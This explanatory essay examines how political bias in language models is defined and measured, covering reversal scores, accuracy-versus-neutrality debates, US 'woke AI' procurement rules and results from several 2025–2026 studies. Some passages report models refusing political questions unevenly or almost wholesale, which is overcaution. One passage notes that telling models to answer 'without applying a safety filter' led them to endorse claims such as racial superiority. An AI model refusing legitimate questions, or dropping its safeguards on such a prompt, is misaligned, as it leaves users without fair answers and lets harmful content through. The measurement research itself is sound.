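Evasion is a fault separate from bias only if the model evades both sides equally. In Timoneda's study, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only 3% of its answers to everyone else. On Catalan independence, it refused almost everyone, whatever their views. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues got usable ratings from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for only 59% of their prompts with user biographies, and the model failed to answer conservative users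 more often than liberal ones.

A model can score zero even if it treats left-wing and right-wing statements unequally. Suppose a model gives a careful, neutral answer to every left-wing statement and refuses to discuss any right-wing one. Its total is zero whether the researcher counts refusals as neutral or drops them. But the model is biased under the reversal definition, because its response differs systematically between a statement and its political opposite. The score doesn't reflect this bias because the formula records only agreement and disagreement.

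## Whether both sides should get the same answer when the evidence favours one

A model can answer a statement and its reversal differently because it favours a political side, or because one version is true and the other is false. Faulborn and colleagues' formula does not distinguish between these two cases. How much this matters depends on the kind of statement pair.

| | Left-wing version | Right-wing version |
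|---|---|---|
| Factual pair | Human activity has caused most of the global warming since 1950. | Human activity has not caused most of the global warming since 1950. |
| Value pair | The death penalty is an unjust punishment for murder. | The death penalty is a just punishment for murder. |

Climate scientists have very strong evidence for the left-wing version of the factual pair. No measurement could settle the value pair, because people who agree on every fact about the death penalty can still disagree about whether it is just.

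### The accuracy objection

The objection to the reversal definition has five premises:

1. An accurate model agrees with claims that the evidence strongly supports and disagrees with claims that the evidence contradicts.
2. In some political pairs, the evidence strongly supports one version and contradicts the other.
3. An accurate model therefore answers the two versions of such a pair differently.
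4. Across all the pairs in a test, the evidence favours one political side more often than the other.
5. Under the reversal definition, a difference that regularly favours one side is bias.

If all five are true, an accurate model counts as biased. Its developer could bring the score to zero only by making the model less accurate or by giving it an opposite slant on other questions.

Premise 4 is the easiest to doubt. If the evidence favours the left on climate change and the right on rent control, as many economists believe, the two differences cancel out. Even where the premise holds, the effect may be small. Suppose a model stays neutral on every value question and answers every factual one correctly. Let f be the share of statements that are factual, and q the share of those on which the evidence favours the left. If both shares are the same for left-worded and right-worded statements,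 then:

*total bias = −f × (2q − 1)*

If a fifth of the statements are factual and the evidence favours the left on three-quarters of those, the total is −0.2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = −0.1. For accuracy alone to produce a total of −0.5, at least half the statements would need clear factual answers that favour the left. The most biased models that Faulborn and colleagues tested were about that far from the centre. Statements about strong leaders or people who refuse work are mainly about values, so accuracy probably explains only a small part of those scores.

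A defender of the definition could also reply, as Galhotra and colleagues did about software, that the score only measures a difference and people must decide whether that difference is a fault. But a developer who reads that a model is "biased" will probably try to fix it, and on the factual pair the fix would make the model worse.

### Bias as departure from the evidence

The rival definition compares the model with the evidence instead of comparing its two answers with each other:

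*departure = the model's confidence in a claim − the confidence that the evidence warrants*

A model that is 50% confident in a claim that warrants 95% confidence has a departure of −45 points, even if it is perfectly balanced between the two sides. The table applies both definitions to four invented models.

| Model | Reversal score, factual pair | Reversal score, value pair | Departure from the evidence, factual pair |
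|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate on facts, neutral on values | −1 | 0 | None |
| Neutral on everything | 0 | 0 | Too little confidence in a true claim |
| Takes the left-wing side on everything | −1 | −1 | None |
| Takes the right-wing side on everything | +1 | +1 | Confidence in a false claim |

The second model counts as unbiased under the reversal score, even though it treats a well-established finding as an open question. The rival definition makes a different mistake: it counts the third model as unbiased, though that model favours one side and is right about the climate only because that side is. The rival definition also can't be applied to the value pair, because no evidence shows which answer is correct, so it can't replace the reversal definition on questions of value.

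*Polistemics* uses a form of this standard that doesn't require deciding which party is right. The researchers give a model a party's own explanation of its position and check whether the response represents it faithfully. They mark a model down for sounding certain when the source is vague or for hedging when the source is clear. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash did well with clear sources but averaged only 80% on the German parties when the sources contradicted each other.

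In another condition, the researchers replaced a party's position with that of its furthest ideological opponent. The overall score hardly changed, but the models softened the party's language more often. A test like this can detect when a model departs from its source, but deciding whether the source is true requires a further judgement about the world.

### The American rules on "woke AI"

The United States government has adopted both ideas at once. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles":

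- *Truth-seeking*: models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
- *Ideological neutrality*: models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not slant their answers to suit "ideological dogmas". The order's one example of a dogma is DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

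The order's examples of bias mix the two standards. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and popes, which is inaccurate. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races, so it treated mirrored requests unequally.

Neither principle in the order requires equal answers to a statement and its reversal. The rule for developers concerns intent, so an unintended lean would not obviously break it. A vendor can also comply by disclosing its ideological judgements, for instance by publishing the system prompt. The order does not specify which principle takes priority if a truthful answer sounds partisan.

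On 11 December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restates both principles but drops the reference to DEI. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts for language models and ask vendors for basic documents, such as a usage policy and a model card. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, and OMB's example of a method is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". OMB gives no rule for scoring a pair in which the evidence favours one side. The guidance lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

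The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, drafted several versions of a contract clause. An early draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), contained both principles and named DEI again, but left out the exception for judgements that the user requests or can see. It also let the government test models on its own undisclosed benchmarks. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a later draft, and the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the disputed points, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

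The final version of GSA's AI contract clause keeps the duty of accuracy but drops most of the language on neutrality. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause no longer bans embedding partisan judgements, and that contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a departure from GSA's normal regulations, and the law firm Wiley expects formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

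By contrast, in a memo dated 20 October 2026, the Pentagon's head of acquisition policy described compliance with the White House directives as mandatory and supplied model contract language for both principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The executive order and OMB's guidance remain in place, so two large federal buyers now apply the same order using noticeably different wording.

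Critics have mostly asked who gets to judge. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, objected that a company's contract would depend on the agency's own definition of "truth-seeking", and predicted censorship and less reliable AI. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves. These complaints conflict, because stricter outside testing would give more power to whoever decided which answers were correct.

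### Accuracy on facts, neutrality on values

Six months before the order, David Rozado had distinguished facts from values more clearly. His report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), recommends that AI systems be accurate about facts and neutral on "lawful normative views". They should avoid taking sides where lawful views about values split the population along party lines. A model could still call slavery wrong, because the parties do not disagree about it.

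Under this proposal, the model in the first row of the table above behaves as it should. The word "lawful" is less helpful, because it excludes very little in the United States, where people may lawfully hold almost any opinion. It would exclude more in countries that ban some extremist speech, so the same model would have to be neutral about different things in different countries.

Rozado's measurements also don't follow the division he recommends. One of his four methods compares models' wording with speeches in Congress, using 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party. "Gun violence" and "minimum wage" are Democratic phrases, while "illegal immigrants" and "balanced budget" are Republican ones. Giving accurate figures on gun violence would therefore make a model look more Democratic. In another method, a grader model rates the sentiment of models' comments on 290 public figures, although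 an unflattering comment may be accurate.

All four methods place conversational models mostly left of centre. Their agreement is decent evidence of a lean because the methods have different weaknesses, but it doesn't show how much of that lean would be acceptable under Rozado's own standard.

### Does training for truth move a model to the left?

If accuracy and political balance conflict, training a model to be truthful might push it towards one side. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested this with *reward models*, which score possible responses so that developers can train a chatbot to produce high-scoring ones.

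The researchers trained reward models, based on three sizes of the open model Pythia, to give true statements high scores and false ones low scores. They used four datasets: facts drawn from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to draw out falsehoods, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They then had the twelve kinds of reward model score 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements. GPT-3.5 had written each pair on a single topic, with instructions to keep the style and length similar.

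In 11 of the 12 cases, the left-wing statements got higher scores on average. The gap usually grew with the size of the model.

Fulay and colleagues checked for two hidden causes of the lean, but its cause remained unknown. The first was political material in the training sets, which made up about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others. They removed what they found before training. The second was wording, which could matter if false statements and right-wing statements both used "not" more often. A very simple model based only on short runs of words showed a similar lean when trained on the machine-written facts, but its results had no clear relationship to the lean on the other three sets.

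The results by topic are only weak evidence that the truth leans left. Each number in the table is the topic's coefficient plus the general one, which gives the difference in score between right-wing and left-wing statements on that topic. A negative number means that the left-wing statements scored higher.

| Topic | Right-wing score minus left-wing score |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
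| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

If knowledge of the facts caused the lean, climate change should show one of the largest gaps. But the gap for labour unions was more than three times as large, and the models preferred right-wing statements on the death penalty. Many disagreements about unions and the death penalty are about values, so training on true and false statements gives a model no good reason to prefer either side. Fulay and colleagues suggest that their models may have learned quirks of the training data instead of truth itself. The models were also small even for 2024, so the result is best read as an early warning that training on apparently neutral facts can have political side effects.

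Later work has found more evidence of a lean but has not settled how it relates to truth. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models with German parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice application, and found a preference for left-leaning parties that was strongest in larger models. This matches the effect of size in the reward models, but Faulborn and colleagues found that size made little difference.

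*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that aligning a model inevitably makes it lean left. Rozado disagrees, because fairly cheap extra training on slanted data can move a model to the left, the centre or the right. This shows that the lean can change, but not that the model would stay equally accurate. An experiment that measured both factual accuracy and political lean as the training changed would settle that question.

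### The same dispute about people

Psychologists had already argued over whether a symmetrical test of bias is fair when the two sides may not be equally right. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 American participants in total. All the experiments used *matched information*, meaning two versions that are as similar as possible except that one suits a person's politics and the other does not.

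In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated invented studies of whether it deters murder. Each group judged the same methods to be better research when the results supported its own view. In a 2003 experiment, Democrats and Republicans liked the same welfare policy more when they believed their own party backed it.

Ditto and colleagues call this bias because a judgement should not change when an irrelevant detail does, which is also the logic of an invariance test in software. They measured the effect as a correlation, where 0 means that people rated both versions alike. The average was 0.245 overall, 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, so they concluded that this kind of bias is about equally strong on both sides.

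Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the conclusion. They argued that the researchers behind the 51 experiments had chosen topics for other purposes and tended to avoid issues on which one side would look worse. They also questioned whether the experiments measured bias, because it can be rational to judge new information in light of what one already believes.

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder and thinks that half of all studies on the subject are sound. Sound studies get the right answer 90% of the time, and unsound ones 50% of the time. The reader should then think a study 62% likely to be sound if it finds deterrence, but only 26% likely if it finds none. The reader has followed the rules of probability and still rates two studies with identical methods very differently.

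Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that prior beliefs should affect what someone believes after reading a study, but that agreement with those beliefs is not a good way to judge the study's quality. There are independent ways to check a method, and a person who ignores them could dismiss every unwelcome finding and never learn anything. For this reason, they had left out experiments that measured only people's general attitudes afterwards. They add that some experiments gave people equal prior beliefs and still found the bias.

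The example partly supports both sides. If the reader inspects the methods and becomes 95% sure that the study is sound before seeing the result, the two figures become 97% and 87%. Most of the gap disappears, so a large gap among people who have read the methods suggests bias. But the remaining 10 points don't require any irrationality, and the experiments can't show how much of an average effect of 0.245 is also rational. The evidence on party endorsements is weaker still, since people may reasonably treat their party's support as a clue to details that the description left out.

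On the choice of topics, Ditto and colleagues point out that the experiments covered abortion, gun control, global warming, taxes and many other disputed issues. A mostly liberal profession might also have picked topics that made conservatives look worse. Ditto and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every political opinion and draw a representative sample from the list. This is a fair reply to Baron and Jost, but it also limits Ditto and colleagues' own claim, because an average over an unrepresentative set of issues is weak evidence about politics as a whole.

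Even a finding that both sides are equally biased would not show which side is right more often. Two people can distort the evidence to the same degree, one starting from a true belief and the other from a false one. Ditto and colleagues measured how people judge information, but the accuracy objection is about whether the resulting beliefs are correct.

For testing language models, the most useful part of the dispute is about what to measure. Tests that use the reversal definition mostly measure agreement with political statements. Ditto and colleagues excluded general political attitudes from their analysis because a person's prior beliefs could explain those attitudes without any bias.

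### Reversing only value questions

The simplest reply to the accuracy objection is to keep factual pairs out of the test. No fact requires a model to prefer one side of the death penalty pair, so a consistent preference there is a political lean.

Many political statements, however, combine factual claims with values. Whether the government should raise the minimum wage depends on how many jobs the increase would eliminate and how much those losses matter compared with higher pay. A model could reject the policy because of how it interprets the economic evidence, without having any right-wing values. Removing every mixed statement from the test would exclude most policies, and with them much of what people argue about.

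People also disagree about which statements are factual. The executive order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI. Yet researchers can investigate the claim "Unconscious bias affects who gets hired" with experiments. Under the truth-seeking principle, a model should report what those experiments found. An official who classes the concept as ideological dogma would see the same answer as a breach of neutrality. How statements are sorted can therefore determine the test's result. Scientific questions can also become political over time, and Fulay and colleagues give climate change as an example.

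A test limited to values would miss a model that misstates the facts to help one side. Researchers could cover this with a separate score:

*factual slant = share of answers with errors that favour the right − share with errors that favour the left*

An accurate model scores zero for bias no matter how often the evidence favours one party, which answers the accuracy objection. But this measure requires an agreed set of right answers, and the most bitter political arguments are often about what those answers are.

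### One standard of evidence

Another reply is that a model should apply equal standards to both sides but need not reach equal conclusions. It may accept one claim and reject its opposite, as long as it would have demanded the same proof for either. Phan and colleagues similarly distinguish a strong stance from unequal scrutiny. A tester could give a model the 1979 death penalty studies with the results switched and ask it to grade the methods. This reversal test would leave the model free to believe whatever the evidence supports.

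The reversal test works well when a tester can change a study's result and nothing else, but real claims rarely allow this. A study that finds no human influence on the climate contradicts much other research, so a careful reader should check it for mistakes more closely than a study that confirms the usual finding. Treating the two studies equally would mean ignoring relevant knowledge, but the extra scrutiny looks just like the double standard the test is meant to detect.

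Existing graders would have trouble telling these apart. Anthropic's measure of even-handedness checks whether both responses have similar depth and evidence. If one side has twenty good studies and the other has two, a model can match the amount of evidence only by leaving out good studies or padding the weaker case. This matters less for the test's many requests for persuasive essays, because the user has asked for one side's best case.

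The standard of evidence can also favour one side, even when a model applies it to everyone. Suppose a model accepts only randomised trials as evidence that a policy works. Researchers can run a trial of a job training scheme much more easily than one of a constitution or a tax system, so the side whose proposals are easier to test will usually look better supported.

### Pairs that both sides accept

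Testers could instead ask experts from both political sides to review each pair, and keep only those that both consider a fair match. This would catch obviously lopsided pairs and make a result harder to dismiss as the work of one side. Balanced approval also relies on both sides, but it has them judge the answers rather than the questions.

Such a panel would probably discard the pairs on which the evidence is most uneven, because experts on the weaker side would not accept that the evidence is uneven, or experts on the stronger side would refuse to treat the two claims as equals. The test would then not cover how a model handles those subjects. Baron and Jost's complaint applies here too, since choosing issues for their balance makes the two sides more likely to look alike. A panel drawn from two camps also leaves out people who belong to neither.

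Experts may also accept a pair for one purpose but not another. Phan and colleagues treated Islam and Christianity as a pair when they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise each. The match seems reasonable for a request to list historical wars fought in each religion's name, although an accurate model would produce two different lists. If the request is to mock believers, some people would object that American Muslims are a small minority and more exposed to hostility, so the same joke could do more harm. Others would reply that a religion's size doesn't affect whether people may criticise it, and that protecting one faith but not another is the bias the test should find.

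Both positions are about values, so more evidence about the two religions would not decide between them. The argument also depends on the country, because Christians are the vulnerable minority in some places. Testers who pair the two religions assume that these differences should not affect the response. If they refuse to pair them, they cannot detect a model that holds one religion to a harsher standard.

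## How the same models score under different definitions

If the definitions all measured the same thing, they would rank models in much the same order. Two tests from mid-2026 help to check this because they cover models that other researchers had tested under other definitions. In June, the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. In July and August, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues had six models write about Swedish politics (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026).

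The table shows these results alongside others for the same five model families. Each row has its own scale, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Definition and measure | Date | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived slant (Hall) | Late summer 2025 | Left | Left | Not noticeably left | Furthest left | — |
| Mirrored requests: even-handedness (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 89% (GPT-5) | 95% (Opus 4.1) | 97% (2.5 Pro) | 96% (Grok 4) | — |
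| Place on a map: Political Compass Test, −2 to +2 (Törnberg and Schimmel) | April 2026 | −1.10 to −1.23 (GPT-5) | −1.10 to −1.23 (Sonnet 4.5) | −1.10 to −1.23 (2.5 Flash) | — | −1.10 to −1.23 (R1) |
| Mirrored requests: even-handedness (Phan and colleagues) | May 2026 | 90% (GPT-5.5) | 90% (Opus 4.7) | 91% (3.1 Pro) | 53% (Grok 4.3) | 82% (V4 Pro) |
| Mirrored requests: even tone (Phan and colleagues) | May 2026 | 38.0% (GPT-5.5) | 39.3% (Opus 4.7) | 40.5% (3.1 Pro) | 25.2% (Grok 4.3) | 33.2% (V4 Pro) |
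| Distance from a population: matches with Swiss referendum results (Barmettler) | June 2026 | 97.9% (GPT-5.4) | 95.8% (Opus 4.6) | Refused 98% (3.1 Pro) | 60.4% (Grok 4.20) | 69.6% (V3.2) |
| One-sidedness: answers with only left-wing arguments (Washington Post, from The Decoder) | June 2026 | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 43% (Opus 4.8) | 7% (3.1 Pro) | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 70% (V4 Pro) |
| Balanced approval: liberal minus conservative approval (Stray and colleagues) | 2026 | +0.12 (GPT-5.4) | +0.06 (Opus 4.6) | +0.07 (3 Flash) | +0.01 (Grok 4.1) | — |
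| Closest Swedish party (Bruinsma and colleagues) | July–August 2026 | Social Democrats, level with the Centre Party (ChatGPT's current model) | Social Democrats (Sonnet 4.6) | Social Democrats (2.5 Pro) | Social Democrats, level with the centre-right Moderates (Grok 4.3) | Social Democrats (V4 Pro) |

Versions differ from row to row, so a family's results may change because the company released a new model. But Phan and colleagues and the Post tested the same versions of four models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 was only one point behind Gemini on even-handedness, but in the Post's test it had the highest share of left-only answers and Gemini had the lowest. Grok 4.3 came last of the four on both measures that use mirrored requests, but it had the second-lowest share of left-only answers.

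The tests are more consistent about which way models lean than about how they rank. GPT models score on the left for perceived slant, the Political Compass Test, the Post's test and balanced approval.

None of the rows is a full reversal score, which would cover original statements, rewordings and political opposites. Faulborn and colleagues tested much older models, and Löhr and colleagues left out the political opposites when they applied the formula to newer ones.

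### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

The Post asked each model 30 political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-wing arguments, only right-wing arguments or both. It told the models to limit each answer to 30 words and to write at an American ninth-grade level, for readers of about 14. By this standard, an answer is balanced if it mentions both sides.

GPT-5.5 gave left-only arguments in 80% of its answers and right-only arguments just once. For example, it backed higher taxes on the wealthy and public health insurance for everyone. Gemini 3.1 Pro included both sides in 93% of its answers, and was the only model to offer an argument in favour when asked whether the United States should conquer new territory. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave left-only arguments in half of its answers.

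Critics objected that 30 words leave little room to present a second side. One critic repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and removed the restrictions step by step.

| Condition | Left-only answers, GPT-5.5 | Left-only answers, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | About 80% | 38.0% |
| The same without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
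| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The first three rows use the same questions and standard, so the differences between them come from the instructions. Part of the effect may come from the sentence "Do not give the essay a title", since people expect an essay to argue for one side. The evidence is weak, because the differences between individual sentences were within the margin of error.

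The word limit makes models more likely to leave out one side, apparently some more than others. It doesn't force them to, since Gemini included both sides within the limit. The Post's result is therefore reasonable evidence about very short answers, but a poor guide to what GPT-5.5 writes without a word limit.

The questions also differ in the last row. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-wing answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-wing one. This removed the question about conquest, to which most Republicans would also answer no. If a test labels an answer right-wing when few right-wing people would give it, a model can look left-wing for agreeing with nearly everyone.

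The critic then had language models regrade the 95 answers that each model had given in this last condition, checking for any preference between the sides. GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of its answers, although 81.1% of its answers included both sides' arguments. Claude showed at least some preference for the left in 29.5%.

Changing only the standard raises the share of GPT-5.5's answers that count as slanted from 15.8% to 72.6%. The higher figure may be somewhat inflated, because some of the questions were loaded. One offered a choice between government control of college classes and "academic freedom", which few conservatives would say they oppose. When the graders instead judged the overall leaning of each answer, 67.4% were left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly left-wing.

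### Writing about Swedish politics

Bruinsma and colleagues used writing tasks because voters often ask chatbots to write something but rarely ask for their opinions. They took 97 policy proposals from three Swedish voting advice applications, added ten of their own, and combined all 107 with 77 tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and social media captions. They wrote a neutral version of each request, one in favour of the proposal and one against it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, the current ChatGPT model and Grok 4.3 together produced 148,302 responses in Swedish.

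Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents Grok as the only model that stood out significantly. The researchers scored each model's texts on each proposal from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour) and correlated the models' scores. Grok did stand out by this measure. Its average correlation with the other five models was 0.63, while the other models' averages ranged from 0.77 to 0.82.

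On a second measure, the GPT model stood out more than Grok. Its scores differed from those of the other models by an average of 0.43 points, compared with 0.35 for Grok. GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, so it tended to rank the proposals as the others did but supported them less strongly. Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of the proposal on 50 issues.

The claim that the models are in the middle is weaker than it sounds. The voting advice applications place every party at −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal, never at zero. A model that wrote perfectly neutral texts would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the party with the mildest answers. All the distances in the study are in that range, from 1.45 to 1.92. Every model was nominally closest to the Social Democrats, but no difference between a model's distances to two parties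 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The supposedly neutral requests also invite agreement. One example asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. This may be why no model wrote mostly critical texts on any proposal in the neutral condition. Two gender proposals show the effect because they point in opposite political directions. One would introduce a third legal gender, and the other would repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. In the last two columns, the algebra of the reversal formula separates a political lean from a habit of supporting whatever the request proposes.

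| | Third legal gender | Repeal of the Act | Lean (half the difference; positive is right) | Habit of support (half the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | −0.46 | +1.92 | +1.19 | +0.73 |
| Average of the other five | +0.83 | +0.79 | −0.02 | +0.81 |

On average, the other five models supported both proposals about equally, so their average lean was almost zero. Grok opposed the left-wing proposal and strongly supported the right-wing one. A general tendency to support proposals can't explain why Grok opposed the left-wing one, though the two proposals are not exact opposites and one pair is a small sample.

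The evidence on migration and crime is less clear. Grok supported deporting dual citizens (+1.55, compared with an average of +0.68 for the other models) and banning burqas and niqabs in public (+1.36, compared with +0.54). But it also wrote one-sided supportive texts more often than any other model, so part of these gaps could come from a greater willingness to argue for whatever the request proposed.

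When the request openly took a side on a proposal, all six models usually took the same side. They wrote supportive texts in 83–93% of cases when the request favoured the proposal, and critical texts in 97–99% when it opposed the proposal. These figures don't separate left-wing proposals from right-wing ones, so they don't show whether the two political sides got equal help.

Bruinsma and colleagues contrast their result with that of a similar American test, in which all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that Sweden is generally further left than the United States. If so, the difference between the results would come from the choice of reference population rather than the models.

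### Political Compass positions under 300 prompts

In September 2026, Debevc and colleagues measured how far a model's position on the Political Compass Test can move when only the way of asking changes. They tested four sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3 and four of Alibaba's Qwen 3. For each model, they drew 300 combinations of settings, including 14 languages, five wordings of the instruction, several answer labels and different option orders. Positions on the test run from −10 to +10 on each axis.

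Changing the language often moved a model's score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction and the answer labels (such as letters or numbers) also had noticeable effects, while compressing the model to save memory had the smallest effect. These shifts are modest compared with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma's average economic score of −2.73, but they matter more when a study compares two models whose scores are half a point apart.

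Telling models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" had a much larger effect. When the models wrote out their answers in English, this instruction moved all twelve model variants towards the authoritarian end, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. The models had become more likely to agree with claims they would normally reject, such as that one race is superior. A reader who saw only the final position might mistake this for a political difference between models.

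The order of the options can affect the score even more. On the standard form, a model that always chose the first option would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end, regardless of the statements' content. Debevc and colleagues corrected for this by reversing both the labels and the order, then averaging the results, which places such a model at zero.

The correction makes a score near zero harder to interpret, so the researchers also checked individual answers. Half of the smallest Gemma's answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction, as expected by chance, compared with about 70% of the largest Gemma's on both axes. The smallest model therefore scored near the center because it did not respond to the statements' content, rather than because it held moderate views.

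Instructing the largest Gemma to answer as a centrist mainly made its answers milder. On economic items, the share of "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" answers fell from 61% to 21%, but the share leaning left fell only from 71% to 64%. The improvement would therefore look large if bias were measured by distance from the centre, but small if it were measured by which side the model takes.

### From short answers to longer writing

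Most tests that place models on a political map use short answers, but people mostly use models to write longer ones. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues collected both kinds of answer from seven open models on the same topics. The multiple-choice and free-text scores had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of cases. Short answers are therefore a useful but rough guide to what a model will write.

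Grading error may explain part of the gap between short answers and free text, even though the study used the middle of three grader models' scores, which correlated well with human judgement (0.85). Two graders reading the same free text put it in the same category (for, neutral or against) only 70–78% of the time.

The answer format also changed which prompts had the most influence. Swapping loaded terms reversed the side that the open models took in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs but only 9.8% of free-text pairs. Politically slanted premises had a larger effect in free text for eight of the ten models in the full study. A multiple-choice test would thus exaggerate the effect of loaded terms and understate the effect of slanted premises, although the researchers also posed the slanted claims differently in the two formats.

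Debevc and colleagues had models write an answer in English first, then choose the option that matched it. Compared with choosing directly, this moved positions by an average of 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points towards the libertarian end, but the margin of error included no change. For Qwen models that reasoned before answering, the shifts were 1.91 and 1.54 points. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly across the two methods, so the sizes of these shifts are uncertain.

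Other researchers have used longer writing without measuring how much the results differ from those of short answers. *POW* (2025) had 27 models write a short essay on each statement of the Political Compass Test, partly because models refuse essays less often than direct questions. Osman and colleagues gave models five direct questions about each politician's post and two open-ended tasks, replying to the post and commenting on it. The stances in their benchmark agree across formats partly because of their consistency filter.

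Although both tests used short answers, Barmettler found that models' agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points from the questionnaire to the Swiss referendums, while their agreement with the centre-right FDP fell by only 6. Extra background explained little of this shift, since models gave the same vote in 81–96% of cases whether they read a summary or the full official booklet with arguments from both sides. Grok was a partial exception, as its share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25% with the full text.

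Barmettler argues that reducing the answer options from four to two cannot explain why the models' closest party changed, but he accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of this reduction from a real change in the models' behaviour.

### The language of the question

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) compared two American models with two Chinese ones in English and Chinese. Lim and Röttger chose 30 issues about the United States and 30 about China from news coverage, and combined them with 100 writing tasks. The issues ranged from American gun violence to censorship in China's entertainment industry. The table shows the share of supportive texts minus the share of critical ones, as in a side score.

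| Model | China-related issues, English | China-related issues, Chinese | US-related issues, English | US-related issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen 3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

On China-related issues, prompting in Chinese instead of English made every model more favourable, and three of the four went from mostly critical to mostly supportive. On US-related issues, it made the American models slightly more favourable and the Chinese models more critical. Averaged over all issues, the prompt's language changed the mix of stances slightly more than the developer's country did.

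The changes between languages are more informative than the scores, because a negative score on an issue such as Chinese cyber-espionage is hardly a sign of prejudice. Lim and Röttger translated the issues by hand, but a phrase can carry a different tone in each language, so wording may account for part of the change. They suggest that English and Chinese training texts describe these issues from different national viewpoints. They caution that the American and Chinese models differ in many ways besides their country of origin.

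They checked their grader against 500 texts that people had labelled, and it scored 0.81 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Bruinsma and colleagues used the same grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same six labels, but have not finished their own check against human judgements. The 0.81 score is therefore some reassurance about the Swedish results, although that check didn't cover Swedish.

Newer models vary greatly in how much language affects their answers. Barmettler gave models the Swiss referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in every language on 97.9% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 93.8%, Llama 4 Maverick on 58.3% and Mistral Large on 50.0%. Mistral answered yes on 17% of the proposals in German and on 82% of those it answered in Romansh, though it refused many questions in that language. Llama answered yes on 94% in Italian.

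These swings look more like changes in the tendency to agree with any statement, which the reversal formula can cancel, than changes in politics. The shifts on China-related issues are different because they favour one country. A left–right score would probably miss them too, since most of those issues have no clear place on that scale.

### Why Grok's results are hard to reconcile

Grok's results vary the most between tests. In late summer 2025, American raters judged it the most left-leaning of the major models. In a test in Sweden a year later, Grok 4.3 took more conservative positions than the other models on migration, crime and gender. In the Post's test, the same version gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones.

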